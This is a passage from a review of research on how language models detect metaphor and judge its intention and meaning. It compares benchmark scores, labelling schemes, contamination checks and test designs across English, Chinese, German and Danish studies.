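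The chain of questions shows where the errors arise. For the word "conversation", the smaller Llama gave the meaning in context as a meaningful exchange of thoughts and feelings, and the basic meaning as a talk between two or more people. These are the same meaning, but the model treated them as distinct, then found them similar and so labelled the word a metaphor. The writer had used "night" for the time of day, but the model first explained it as a difficult or vulnerable moment, and each later step built on that mistake.

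### Chinese texts and a change of unit

Two Chinese studies show how much scoring choices alone can change a result. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Interpretable Chinese Metaphor Identification via LLM-Assisted MIPVU Rule Script Generation*, wrote programs they call rule scripts. These ask a 2023 version of GPT-4 narrow questions, such as what a word's most concrete meaning is, and then apply fixed rules to the answers. One script follows MIPVU. The others look for a complete comparison between two things, for a clash of emotion, or for words such as "like" that signal a simile.

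Huang and Liu ran the MIPVU script on the PSU Chinese Metaphor Corpus, which has 35,745 words and punctuation marks, 9.2% of them metaphorical by MIPVU's rules. The script's F1 was 0.472 for marking individual words as metaphorical and 0.829 for judging whether each sentence contained a metaphor.

The second figure looks much better partly because the question is much easier. A script that marks the wrong word in a sentence still gets credit if there is a metaphor elsewhere in it. The published figures imply that about 1,100 of the 1,723 sentences contain at least one metaphor. A program that said yes to every sentence would therefore score about 0.78, only a little below the script's 0.829.

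The choice of definition had an even larger effect. On the same sentences, the script that looked for comparisons between two things scored 0.311 and the simile script scored 0.018, because the labels include many metaphors that those definitions exclude. The MIPVU and simile scripts agreed no more than they would by chance (kappa 0.001). These low scores are not evidence of poor recognition, because the scripts followed their own rules.

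A correct label is also weak evidence that the model reasoned correctly. Two trained annotators checked the explanations behind 50 of the MIPVU script's decisions and gave them an average score of 0.64, with half credit for partly correct explanations. The most common error was giving the wrong basic meaning for a word.

Trained detectors do better on this corpus, as they do in English. In *A Reproducible Multi-Architecture Baseline for Token-Level Chinese Metaphor Identification*, Wu (2026) adapted MelBERT to Chinese and reached 0.728 on documents not used in training. A fine-tuned chat model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, reached 0.616. Its precision was similar, but it missed more metaphors.

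*Cross-Dataset Stability of Expert-Informed Skill Prompting and Fine-Tuning* (Wu and Liu, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, the newest model in any of these studies, in August 2026. The model labelled whole sentences from three Chinese collections as metaphorical or not. Wu and Liu report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for metaphorical and non-metaphorical sentences, on a scale of 0 to 100. With one direct prompt and no examples, the model scored 90.8 on one collection, 81.9 on another and 66.7 on the third.

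The third collection labels similes and exaggeration as non-metaphorical, and with the direct prompt the model gave 319 false alarms on its 595 non-metaphorical sentences. When Wu and Liu added written instructions based on MIP's comparison of meanings, false alarms fell to 149, the model missed almost no additional metaphors, and its score rose to 82.6. The instructions made the model stricter, which suited this collection's strict labels. On the other two collections, where the labels are less strict, the model missed more metaphors and its scores fell to 83.2 and 79.1.

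The problem remained after fine-tuning. After training on one collection, Qwen3.6-27B scored 91.2 on new sentences from it but 76.8 on the collection that excludes similes.

Qwen3.6-27B is a mid-sized open model, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Since o3 did much better than the small open models on film reviews, the strongest current models may well score higher than anything reported here, though how much higher would depend on the labels.

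### Why the scores are so far apart

The table below gives the word-by-word scores for models without fine-tuning. The last row shows the result when Huang and Liu changed the scoring unit.

| Study | Model | What the model saw | Labels | Unit scored | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuoli and colleagues | o3 | whole reviews | phrases | word | 0.76 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-4 | separate sentences | MIPVU, conventional only | word | 0.30 |
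| Reimann and Scheffler | Llama 3.1 8B | one word at a time, with its text | MIPVU | word | 0.43 |
| Huang and Liu | GPT-4 | one word at a time, with its sentence | Chinese MIPVU | word | 0.47 |
| Huang and Liu | GPT-4 | the same | the same | sentence | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning cannot explain the gap between the first two rows. With no examples, o3 scored 0.73 on film reviews, while the best of Liang and colleagues' prompts without examples scored 0.23.

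The labels are a strong candidate. Fuoli and colleagues' film coders marked about one expression per 23 words, whereas the VU news labels cover about one word in 6.5. The film coders worked by phrase, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable, but these coders evidently left unmarked much of what MIPVU would mark. Fuoli and colleagues ask whether a phrase-based approach is more intuitive for both models and people.

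Results also depend on the model. Fuoli and colleagues found a gap of 0.20 between OpenAI's models and the open ones, using the same reviews, labels and scoring for both, which is fairly good evidence that the models differ in ability. GPT-4 from 2023 is older than any of the OpenAI models they tested.

The wording of a prompt can make a similar difference, at least for an older model. The score for one of Liang and colleagues' prompts rose from 0.08 to 0.28 when they added a single example. GPT-4 may have learned the answer format from the example as much as the task. Liang and colleagues and Wu both found that models did badly when they had to label words as the beginning, inside or outside of a metaphor. Fuoli and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having the model copy out the review and insert tags.

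There is little evidence on how context affects a model's marking of metaphors. Fuoli and colleagues object to single-sentence tests, and context probably makes some difference, but they did not give the same model the same reviews one sentence at a time. In their results, scores were slightly lower for longer reviews.

No study has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the 0.50 difference each one explains. Running o3 on the VU news texts, or the older GPT-4 on the film reviews, would help a lot to separate their effects. If o3 also fell to 0.30 on the VU texts, the labels and format would be the cause, and the film-review result would be much weaker evidence of progress.

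### Are the models close to human reliability?

Fuoli and colleagues write that the models' performance is not far from human reliability. They compare the F1 of 0.79 with the published kappas for MIP and MIPVU, but acknowledge that F1 and kappa are not directly comparable.

Two models with similar F1 scores can have very different kappas. Precision, recall and the share of metaphorical words are enough to calculate each model's kappa against the reference labels. Kappa is about 0.24 for GPT-4's best result in Liang and colleagues' study and about 0.03 for Mistral-Small, which marked nearly everything. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.32. F1 ignores the literal words that a model correctly leaves unmarked, so it hardly penalises a model for marking the whole text.

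The same calculation for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini needs some assumptions. If its precision and recall were both 0.79, and the coders marked between 5% and 15% of the words, its kappa would be between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.85 between the coders. On this rough estimate, after allowing for chance, the model disagreed with the coders about 1.5 times as much as they disagreed with each other.

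The claim is reasonable for one fine-tuned model, tested on one kind of text against labels from the same people whose labels it was trained on. It does not hold for the models that worked from MIPVU, where trained analysts reach about 0.85 and GPT-4 reached 0.24. The film-review model's estimated 0.75 to 0.78 also does not show that it is more reliable than the analysts who averaged 0.56 to 0.70 with MIP, because the model and the analysts applied different rules to different texts. A fair test would have a model and a new human coder mark the same unseen reviews, and compare both with the original coders in the same units.

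A model can be useful in practice without matching a trained analyst. MetaphorAID, a tool from the Hungarian university ELTE (2026), shows an analyst the model's label, its reasoning and the dictionary meanings, and the analyst approves or overrides the label. ELTE reports a balanced accuracy of nearly 80%, which is the average of the share of metaphors the tool finds and the share of literal expressions it leaves unmarked. The analyst's check is essential because, if both shares were 80% in a text with the same proportion of metaphors as the VU corpus, more than half of the tool's marks would be false alarms and its F1 would be about 0.52.

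### Had the models seen the answers?

Liang and colleagues used four newly labelled news articles to test for contamination. If GPT-4 had memorised the VU labels, it should have done better on the VU texts than on the new articles, but it did worse. With no examples, its median F1 across the prompts was 0.16 on the VU texts and 0.30 on the new articles. With one example, the figures were 0.24 and 0.38.

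This is decent evidence that memorised labels did not raise GPT-4's score. It is not conclusive, because the new set has only 34 sentences and may be easier. Its sentences are longer, averaging 25.6 words compared with 20.7, which gives the model more context. The result also applies only to that version of GPT-4. A later model may have been trained on the VU labels, which have been public for years.

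A model is more likely to have already read the answers when the test sentences are famous. In *Science is Exploration*, Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan (2024) turned MIP into a prompt for three OpenAI models and took some of their test sentences from Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), one of the best-known books on metaphor. Fuoli and colleagues report that GPT-4o found every metaphor in 74% of those sentences. Linguists have quoted and explained the book's examples for more than forty years, so GPT-4o had probably read that many of them were metaphors.

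Test items can also appear in the researchers' own fine-tuning data. Wu and Liu found 40 sentences in two of their test collections that were also in their training collection, and removed them. Wu kept each document's sentences together when dividing the Chinese corpus, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and style, and training on some of them makes the rest easier to label.

The film reviews were on the open web before Fuoli and colleagues ran their tests, so the models may have seen the texts. Because the researchers have also put the marked versions online, anyone who repeats the experiment with a newer model will need to mark some new reviews by hand.

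## Tests of whether the figure was intended

A model could correctly mark every metaphor in a film review and still be unable to tell which ones the reviewer wanted readers to notice. Metaphor labels don't record that intention, so researchers need separate labels to test for it. Metaphor scholars disagree about whether anyone can produce those labels from the text alone.

### Deliberate metaphor and its critics

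Most of this work draws on the theory of Gerard Steen, one of the linguists who developed MIPVU. In *From three dimensions to five steps*, Steen (2011) calls a metaphor deliberate when the audience must attend to the source as a subject in its own right and use it to think about the target. When the Dutch football coach Rinus Michels said "Football is war", he invited listeners to consider war and draw conclusions about football. "Lakoff attacked Glucksberg", about two academics, does not normally invite such a comparison, because a reader can pick the sense of "attack" that fits a debate.

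Deliberate metaphors need not be novel. Headline writers, for example, often pun on conventional ones. A metaphor can also count as deliberate even if the speaker isn't conscious of using it. Steen also accepts that an audience may miss a deliberate metaphor or see a comparison that the speaker never intended. A test-maker therefore has to decide whether the labels should record the writer's intention or the reader's impression.

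The psychologist Raymond Gibbs has opposed the theory for years. Gibbs (2011), in *Are 'deliberate' metaphors really deliberate?*, argues that deliberate and conventional metaphors work more alike than scholars assume. Michelli (2026), in *Why That Metaphor?*, sets out two of his objections. The first is that no feature of the wording separates deliberate metaphors from the rest. The second is that nobody can observe a speaker's intentions, and speakers are often wrong about their own.

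Gibbs supports the second objection with psychology experiments. In one from 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They took the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Writers may be just as wrong about why they chose a metaphor.

The two men also disagree about what would count as evidence. *Debate between Steen and Gibbs in Journal of Pragmatics* (van den Heerik, 2015) summarises a 2015 exchange in which Gibbs reported an experiment that he considered a failed test of the theory. Steen replied that the experiment had misrepresented the theory, and Gibbs answered that Steen had not explained how to run it properly. Gibbs's complaint is fair, because a theory about what readers attend to ought to predict something experimenters can check. In a later article, Gibbs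 and a co-author wrote that the theory would take metaphor studies "back to the stone ages of scholarship".

Michelli answers the objection about hidden intentions by giving up the claim that an intention is something in the speaker's head. He borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason. Whether an action is intentional depends on how we describe it. If you pick up a pen to write a note, not knowing that it is Smith's, you intentionally take a pen but do not intentionally take Smith's pen. To apply this to metaphor, we ask what reason a competent reader would attribute to the wording, which the reader can answer without access to the writer's mind.

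Readers do seem to make such attributions. Michelli cites experiments by Gibbs and two colleagues in which people read comparisons that supposedly came from either a famous poet or a computer program. They engaged more with a comparison when they believed a poet had written it.

This reply makes labelling possible, but the labels then record what a reader considers a plausible reason. A model can match them without identifying what the writer had in mind.

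Steen's position has since changed. In *The Ambiguity of Metaphor*, Steen explores the idea that most metaphors allow both a deliberate and a non-deliberate reading. Michelli objects that this blurs the category from the start. Allowing both readings would also make tests harder to score, because a model that disagreed with the label might have chosen the other legitimate reading.

### Labelling "potentially deliberate" metaphor

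*DMIP* (Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues, 2018) gave a more practical answer to the complaint that nothing in the wording identifies a deliberate metaphor. It introduced the Deliberate Metaphor Identification Procedure, in which the analyst reads the whole text, finds the metaphors with MIPVU, and decides for each one whether the source is part of what the sentence refers to. If it is, or if the analyst is in doubt, the metaphor counts as potentially deliberate, and the analyst must write down how the source enters the meaning. The label includes "potentially" because the analyst's only evidence is the text.

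*Metaphor in communication*, by the same researchers, analyses a newspaper headline which says that woodland "has usurped the ancient cattle thieves of the Cheviot Hills". The dictionary's only sense of "usurp" is to take someone else's job or position without any right to it. That sense doesn't cover trees, so the reader has to imagine the woodland as a person who has pushed the thieves out, and the analyst marks "usurped" as potentially deliberate. The analyst leaves "into" unmarked in "insights into evolution" because it has an established abstract sense and gives the reader no reason to think of movement.

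When the researchers applied the procedure to the VU Amsterdam corpus, they marked 1,079 metaphors as potentially deliberate, which is 4.36% of the metaphors in the corpus and about one in 172 of all its words. They were unsure about 142 of them. Potentially deliberate metaphors were more common than expected in news and fiction, and among nouns and adjectives.

Two coders tested the procedure on 900 metaphors and agreed on 97.33%, but they marked so few that kappa was only 0.69. These figures imply that each coder marked about 40 metaphors, and that only about 29 were marked by both. One of the coders then labelled the other 23,862 metaphors alone. A model that disagreed with a fair number of the labels could therefore be doing as well as a second trained analyst.

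Using the procedure, people can find potentially deliberate metaphors with moderate reliability, which partly answers Gibbs's first objection. The procedure does not address his second objection. The journalist may have wanted readers to imagine trees as usurpers, or may have thought "usurped" was just a stronger word for "replaced".

### Looking for the signs

Some researchers avoid a yes-or-no label and look for features of the text that make a metaphor more noticeable. Tan and Bloem (2024), in *Broadening the coverage of computational representations of metaphor through Dynamic Metaphor Theory*, call these features metaphoricity cues. On their view the same metaphor can be inactive in one passage and active in another, depending on what surrounds it. They illustrate the cues with texts from the trade dispute between the United States and China:

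| Cue | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mapping | stating outright that the target is the source | "World Trade Organization is a catastrophe" |
| Marking | a word such as "like", "as" or "literally" that points to the source | "use our huge trade deficit with China as leverage" |
| Repetition | using the same metaphor again and again | "stole our factories, stole our plants, stole our wealth" |
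| Novelisation | a new metaphor that brings in a new source | "China is a top student" among the members of the trade organisation |

Bas, Bloem and Tan (2026), in *Towards Dynamic Metaphor Identification*, tested three OpenAI reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high) on these four cues and a fifth, emphasis, using texts from US discourse on trade. The models did best on repetition and emphasis and worst on novelisation.

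One would expect this order if the models were relying on what is visible on the page. A model can find a repeated word by comparing parts of the text, but to recognise a new metaphor, it has to know how people normally talk about trade and notice that this speaker talks about it differently.

Repetition is also a doubtful sign of intention. Tan and Bloem quote Donald Trump on cases at the World Trade Organization: "Almost every case, we were lost, lost, lost". In their reading, the repetition activates a metaphor of trade as a competition. But "lose" is the ordinary word for failing to win a legal case, and Trump may have repeated it only to stress how many cases there were. A model that spots the repetition has correctly found emphasis, but this doesn't show whether the audience was supposed to think of a contest.

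Extended metaphor is a harder sign to detect, because the model has to recognise that several words share a mapping. *The Struggles of Large Language Models*, by Reimann and Scheffler, takes an example from a report on Welsh rugby. Officials who arranged some risky fixtures "were playing with fire" and ended up "consumed in conflagration of their own making". The second phrase develops the image in the first, which suggests that the journalist was thinking about fire.

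Reimann and Scheffler used 281 posts from Christian forums on Reddit. Human annotators had found extended metaphor in 72 of them. Three models judged whether each post contained one, first with a basic prompt, then with an explanation of source and target, and finally with two examples added. The table gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets.

| Model | Basic prompt | Source and target explained | Two examples added |
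|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 (0.38, 0.67) | 0.49 (0.36, 0.79) | 0.42 (0.46, 0.39) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 (0.46, 0.62) | 0.53 (0.41, 0.72) | 0.48 (0.46, 0.50) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 (0.53, 0.33) | 0.41 (0.56, 0.32) | 0.32 (0.59, 0.22) |

Flagging every post as containing an extended metaphor would score 0.41, so none of these results is good. The Llama models flagged far too many posts. With source and target explained, the 8B model wrongly flagged 102 of the 209 posts without an extended metaphor, and the 70B model wrongly flagged 74. GPT-4o-mini flagged fewer posts and missed at least two-thirds of the true cases. It still did better than chance, because more than half of the posts it flagged contained an extended metaphor, compared with about a quarter of all the posts.

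In 44 of its 102 false alarms, the 8B model read literal text as metaphorical. For example, one post advised checking local rules "before you turn your backyard into a garden or homeless shelter", and the model took "backyard", "garden", "homeless" and "shelter" for metaphors. In another 39, it found real metaphors but joined ones with different sources, such as "burned" and "hook-up" in a complaint about having "been burned by the hook-up culture". The 70B model misread literal text only 23 times but still joined unrelated metaphors 33 times. The larger model was evidently better at telling metaphorical wording from literal wording, but not much better at judging whether two metaphors belonged together.

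Even when the models correctly answered yes, they may have recognised little of the extended metaphor. They also had to list the words that made it up, and only 8% to 13% of the words they listed were labelled as part of it.

People found the task hard too. The two annotators disagreed about extended metaphor in 40 posts, and after discussion they counted 33 of these among the 72 positive cases. If every disagreement was about whether a post contained an extended metaphor, the annotators had independently agreed on only 39 of the positive cases. Scoring one annotator against the other would then give an F1 of 0.66. The best model scored 0.53, which is lower but much closer to 0.66 than to a perfect score of 1.

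Steen himself warns against reading too much into a run of related metaphors, since people who keep describing an argument in terms of war may just be using the usual vocabulary for arguments. The rugby report is convincing because "conflagration" is an unusual word for a fixture problem. A page of "attack", "defend" and "position" would be much weaker evidence that the metaphor was intended.

A study of German sermons shows how a model can learn a sign of deliberate metaphor and then misapply it. Laarmann-Quante and Dipper (2026) wanted a program to suggest deliberate metaphors to human annotators. In *Harder than Finding the Lost Sheep?*, they fine-tuned several older language models, much smaller than today's chat models, on sermons, talks, Reddit posts and the VU corpus. Only about 2% of the words in the sermons belong to deliberate metaphors. Some of these are conventional metaphors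 that the context makes vivid again. "Caught in the past" is a stock phrase, but one preacher used similar words just after "the shackles of guilt and debt", so the listener pictures a prisoner.

The highest recall was 0.70, with a precision of 0.10, so an annotator using that model would have to reject nine suggestions out of ten. A better-balanced model had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.32. Recall was best when the models saw one sentence at a time, although Laarmann-Quante and Dipper had expected more context to help, since preachers often develop an image over several sentences. Single sentences may have worked better because the researchers trained the models only on passages containing metaphors, and metaphors make up a larger share of a single sentence than of a longer passage.

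Many false alarms involved quotation marks. Preachers often put a metaphor in quotation marks, as in a question about whether we are already, so to speak, "at our destination". The models had learned to associate quotation marks with deliberate metaphor but not to distinguish this use from others, so they also marked words that were in quotation marks because the preacher was quoting someone.

### Asking a reader about purpose

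Another kind of test starts from a known metaphor and asks the model what it was for. Michelli, Tong and Shutova (2024), in *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use*, drew up nine categories of purpose. The first, lexicalised metaphor, covers phrases such as "I fell in love", where the metaphor is the normal way of saying something. The others are artistic use, visualisation, persuasion, explanation, argument, social interaction, humour and heuristic reasoning, which provides a model for thinking about a theory or an artwork. "I'm a doormat in the world of boots" is an example of humour. Saying that someone "passed away" is an example of social interaction, because the speaker is considering the listener's feelings.

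One of the researchers labelled 988 metaphors from the VU corpus, giving each up to three purposes. The selection favoured similes and novel metaphors because these were expected to have more interesting purposes. GPT-4 Turbo then had to choose one category for each metaphor. Its accuracy was 42.99% without examples and 44.68% with five. Random guessing among nine categories would match any single label about 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but it was wrong on more than half of the metaphors.

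Some of its errors may come from missing information, because a sentence's category can depend on its audience, which the sentence alone may not reveal. "The atmosphere is the blanket of gases that surrounds the earth" counts as explanation because a teacher is addressing pupils. "A gas is like a collection of billiard balls in random motion" does much the same thing, but it counts as heuristic reasoning because specialists are talking to one another.

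Michelli and colleagues follow Anscombe, so their labels record the reason a reader attributes to the words. This is closer to intention than counting repetitions, but the score still measures agreement with a reader, and mostly with one reader.

### Asking the writer

Researchers who study sarcasm have tried asking writers whether they meant to be sarcastic. Earlier datasets used tweets that had a hashtag such as #sarcasm, or that outsiders had labelled. Both methods favour obvious cases. Outsiders can only mark the sarcasm they recognise, so they label subtler sarcasm as sincere.

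For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy had writers label their own tweets, 777 of which were sarcastic. *iSarcasm* separates intended sarcasm, which the writer means as sarcastic, from perceived sarcasm, which the audience interprets as sarcastic. The best detectors of the time did much worse on this dataset than on earlier ones. Oprea and Magdy take this as a sign that the earlier datasets may have been biased or too easy.

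Readers can miss sarcasm that was intended or perceive sarcasm that wasn't. Suppose someone posts "Lovely weather again" during a week of rain. Friends in the same town will get the joke, but a reader abroad may take it as a cheerful remark. Someone else may post the same words sincerely, and a follower may assume they are joking. If readers supply the labels, a model gets credit for repeating these mistakes. Another dataset, SPIRS, collects both intended and perceived sarcasm by using what people say later in the conversation. If the person who posted the remark writes "I was being sarcastic", the sarcasm was intended. If another user says that the person was being sarcastic, the sarcasm was perceived.

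If a tweet's author labelled "Lovely weather again" sarcastic and a model takes it literally, the model may have misread it, or the tweet may not contain enough information for anyone to tell. A test of intended sarcasm therefore needs scores from human readers who see only the same text. Without those scores, a low model score could be due to the tweets as much as the model.

One task in iSarcasmEval, a public competition held in 2022, reduced this problem. Writers supplied a sincere rewording of each sarcastic text, and the competing systems had to pick the sarcastic version from the pair. Since both versions make the same point, the topic gives little help in telling them apart. However, the task is easier than detecting sarcasm unprompted, because one of the two versions is always sarcastic.

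Gibbs's doubts about self-knowledge apply less strongly to writers labelling their own tweets than to metaphor. The people who chose the stockings were wrong about what had caused their choice. A writer who labels a tweet only has to report what they meant by it, and Michelli accepts that people can usually report intentions they were conscious of, provided they are honest. But a columnist asked whether "attacked" was supposed to bring war to mind might well construct an answer on the spot.

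Of the designs so far, only author-labelled sarcasm scores a model against the writer's own account of what was intended, though a tester who plants an allusion in a passage also knows what was intended. The purpose categories and deliberateness labels score the model against a reader's judgement, and the trade cues score it against features of the wording. To learn whether a model relies on those features, a tester would need cases in which they mislead, such as a sarcastic remark with no exaggeration or a metaphor that a speaker repeats out of habit.

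## Questions about what a figure means

Readers can often dispute why a writer used a metaphor, but usually not what it means, so meaning is easier to test. Researchers have used three main formats: the model chooses between two readings, judges whether another sentence follows from the metaphor, or picks or writes a paraphrase. All three measure interpretation, so a good score is only weak evidence that the model also noticed the metaphor.

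### Choosing between two readings

*Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called Fig-QA. One item gives the sentence "The clothing has the smell of a crowded gym" and two readings, that the clothing smells pleasant and that it smells awful. Each sentence has a partner that begins the same way but ends with a comparison of opposite meaning, so a model can't answer from the opening words. According to *LMs stand their Ground* (2023), Fig-QA has 10,256 examples, and the early models did better on them when the comparison relied on a visible or physical property such as height, mass or colour.

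People chose the right reading for 94.42% of the 1,146 metaphors in the test set. GPT-3, the largest model that Liu and colleagues tried, scored 68.41%; guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa reached 90.32%, but only after training on 8,016 similar metaphors. A year later, GPT-4 scored 91.27% with no such training and no examples, as Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) report in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*.

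Some of that improvement may come from a change of method. Liu and colleagues joined the metaphor to each reading with the words "that is to say" and checked which version GPT-3 gave a higher probability. Ichien and colleagues asked GPT-4 which reading was better. On 3.35% of the questions, GPT-4 replied that neither reading was a direct interpretation, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. When it did choose, it was right about 94.4% of the time, the same as people.

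Fig-QA is now mainly of historical interest. A 2023 model nearly matched people on it, so it can't distinguish between the models of 2026. GPT-4's training data ended before Fig-QA came out, but later models may have trained on it.

### Judging whether a sentence follows

In an inference test, the model reads a premise and judges whether a second sentence follows from it. If the premise is "Her mind is a steel trap", it follows that she remembers everything, however insignificant. A model that took the trap literally would have no basis for that judgment.

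A model can answer many of these items without understanding the figure, because researchers often made a pair by changing only a word or two of a sentence. The sentences in one pair differ only in whether spring comes "with all its blunder" or "with all its splendor". A model can reject this pair because the two words clash, without considering what it means for a season to blunder. Items from natural text can be just as easy. A model doesn't need to know what a muse is to infer "She was Chanel's muse" from a sentence saying that she was Chanel's muse for seven years.

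In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) examined how much such features matter, using five English datasets. Four of these, Figurative-NLI, IMPLI, FLUTE and Fig-QA, consist largely of sentences written or rewritten for the purpose. The fifth, their own Meta4XNLI, adds metaphor labels to natural sentences from existing inference tests.

They tested seven open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Gemma 3. The models had to answer "entailment" or "other" to some prompts and yes or no to others. The prompts also varied in the help they gave. Some contained no examples, some contained one for each answer, and a third kind, which the researchers call chain-of-thought, also explained the steps of the task. But the models had no room to write out their reasoning, because the researchers limited answers to five tokens (words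 or pieces of words).

Without examples, the smaller models did little better than chance. Explaining the steps helped some of them a lot. Llama 3 8B averaged 61.0% with examples alone and 81.5% with the explanation. Qwen2.5 72B was the best model overall, averaging 90.7% across its five scores with the fullest prompt.

To find out whether metaphor was causing the errors, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri had another model, Cohere's Command R+, reword every metaphorical sentence literally. If it was, scores should have risen, but Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy fell on all five datasets. The table gives its accuracy before and after the rewording, along with the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other. A low number means the two sentences share most of their wording.

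| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Edits, original | Edits, reworded | Words per sentence, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 613 | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 | 7.3 |
| IMPLI | 668 | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 | 9.1 |
| Meta4XNLI | 598 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 | 16.0 |
| FLUTE | 248 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 | 8.7 |
| Fig-QA | 2,188 | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 | 7.0 |

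Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that shared wording and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. The top two rows support the point about wording. The pairs in those rows have the most overlap and the highest scores, and they lost the most accuracy when rewording reduced the overlap.

The rest of the table fits less well. Meta4XNLI has by far the least overlap and the longest sentences, yet Qwen2.5 72B did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score. Rewording added only about one word per sentence, which seems too little to explain a drop of seven points. On Fig-QA, the four smallest models improved by 1.5 to 7.3 points after the rewording, even though the overlap had decreased, so metaphor was probably an obstacle for them.

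The reworded sentences are also unreliable. Command R+ turned "muse" into "worked as a model", which changes the meaning and makes the original answer wrong. It also replaced the steel trap with a "very sharp" mind, which is still a metaphor, and "an excellent memory". Qwen2.5 72B then answered that it did not follow that she remembers everything. This counted as an error, but it is defensible, because someone with an excellent memory can still forget things. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri examined such errors by hand and describe these problems, but do not report how many errors came from bad rewording.

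The published averages also exaggerate the drop for the Qwen and Gemma models, because the average before the rewording leaves out Fig-QA and the average after it leaves out Meta4XNLI. Qwen2.5 72B drops from 92.1% to 85.9% in the published averages, but from 90.7% to 86.4% over all five datasets.

The study gives good reason to distrust a high score on pairs with nearly identical wording. It does not establish that metaphor matters less than overlap, because the rewording changed both at once. Experiments that change one feature of a sentence at a time would test that better.

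### Choosing or writing a paraphrase

Tong, Choenni and colleagues (2024) built the *Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset for LLMs* (MUNCH) with wrong answers meant to catch a model that relies on a word's literal sense. They took 2,953 sentences from the VU Amsterdam corpus, favouring less conventional metaphors, and had people replace the metaphorical word. For "progress up the company ladder", the right replacement for "ladder" is "hierarchy" and the wrong one is "steps", which fits a real ladder. The model is given two candidates and answers whether the first, the second, both or neither is right.

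The three models tested, two early LLaMA models and GPT-3.5, mostly scored below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 17% with whole sentences as options and no mention of metaphor. The larger LLaMA and GPT-3.5 tended to accept both candidates, which was the right answer for only 45 of the 1,492 items. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models confused source and target. That is plausible for "steps" and "hierarchy", but a model that tended to answer "both" whatever the item would get the same score.

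Later models do better. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, tested three small Qwen3 models as part of a study on creativity. When the prompt did not mention metaphor, the models scored 42%, 50% and 53% on the whole-sentence items, from smallest to largest. When the prompt identified the metaphorical word, the smallest model did no better, but the other two gained four or five points. The largest model has only eight billion parameters, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

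MUNCH also has a version in which the model writes the replacement word itself, so it can't guess among options, but this makes scoring harder. A model gets credit only if its word matches one that a person supplied, and people often differ. Up to five people answered for each sentence, and in 39% of the sentences no two gave the same word. For "attack" in a sentence about an attack on "the Pharisees" of British society, they suggested "remarks", "views", "offense", "incursion" and "disagreement". For "repulsive", people wrote "revolting", "disgusting", "awful" and "grotesque", so GPT-3.5 got no credit for "odious". On average, GPT-3.5's five most probable answers included only 32% of the words that people had supplied, and some of the misses must be differences of taste.

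### Wrong options that diagnose the error

A score alone does not show why a model chose the wrong reading. To address this, lexicographers and linguists in Denmark wrote each wrong option, or distractor, to attract a particular kind of mistake.

*The Danish Idiom Dataset* (Sørensen, Nimb and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,000 idioms with its dictionary definition and three wrong ones, and explains what each wrong choice suggests. A model that picks the literal definition has probably not recognised the phrase as an idiom. One that picks the false figurative definition has recognised an idiom but does not know its meaning. For example, the Danish for "come apart at the seams" means to have a breakdown, and its false figurative definition is to obsess over unimportant details. The third wrong option is the definition of an unrelated idiom, and choosing it suggests a more general problem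 with Danish or with the task.

Schneidermann, Nimb and colleagues (2026), in *DAMETA*, applied the idea to metaphors in sentences. Their 900 items come from an annotated corpus, the Danish dictionary and newspaper reviews of culture. Each has one correct paraphrase and three wrong ones, all written by people:

| Wrong option | What it offers | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| False literal | a usually concrete reading of the word | the model did not treat the word as a metaphor |
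| False figurative | a usually abstract reading that is wrong here | the model looked for a metaphor but misread it |
| Contradictory | a figurative reading that conflicts with the right one | the model may have found the topic but not what the sentence claims about it |

The last entry is an inference from the design. Schneidermann and colleagues tested seven models and gave 5% of the items to people for comparison. The false figurative paraphrase was the strongest distractor for the models when the prompt identified the word as a metaphor, and the false literal one was the strongest when it did not.

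This is useful evidence about the value of a hint. A model told that the word is a metaphor can discard the literal option without reading the sentence, so part of what looks like interpretation comes from the experimenter's hint. But the change in the type of error does not by itself show how many more answers were right.

The idiom dataset gives a rough idea of that. GPT-4o-mini chose the right definition 75.7% of the time when the prompt asked for the "definition" of a "fixed expression". It did about ten points worse when the prompt asked only which option best explained a string of words, mostly because it chose the literal option more often. But some of its answers were unstable. Of the idioms for which it chose an unrelated definition with the second prompt, it got 52% right with the first, even though the words "fixed expression" do little to rule out the definition of another idiom.

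Good distractors are also hard to write. Sørensen and colleagues dropped idioms, such as "speak freely from the liver", if they could not invent a sensible literal reading for them, so the remaining idioms may be easier to take literally than most. They also found that some of their false figurative definitions were broad enough to cover the true meaning, so a model that chose one had hardly made a mistake.

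### Invented idioms

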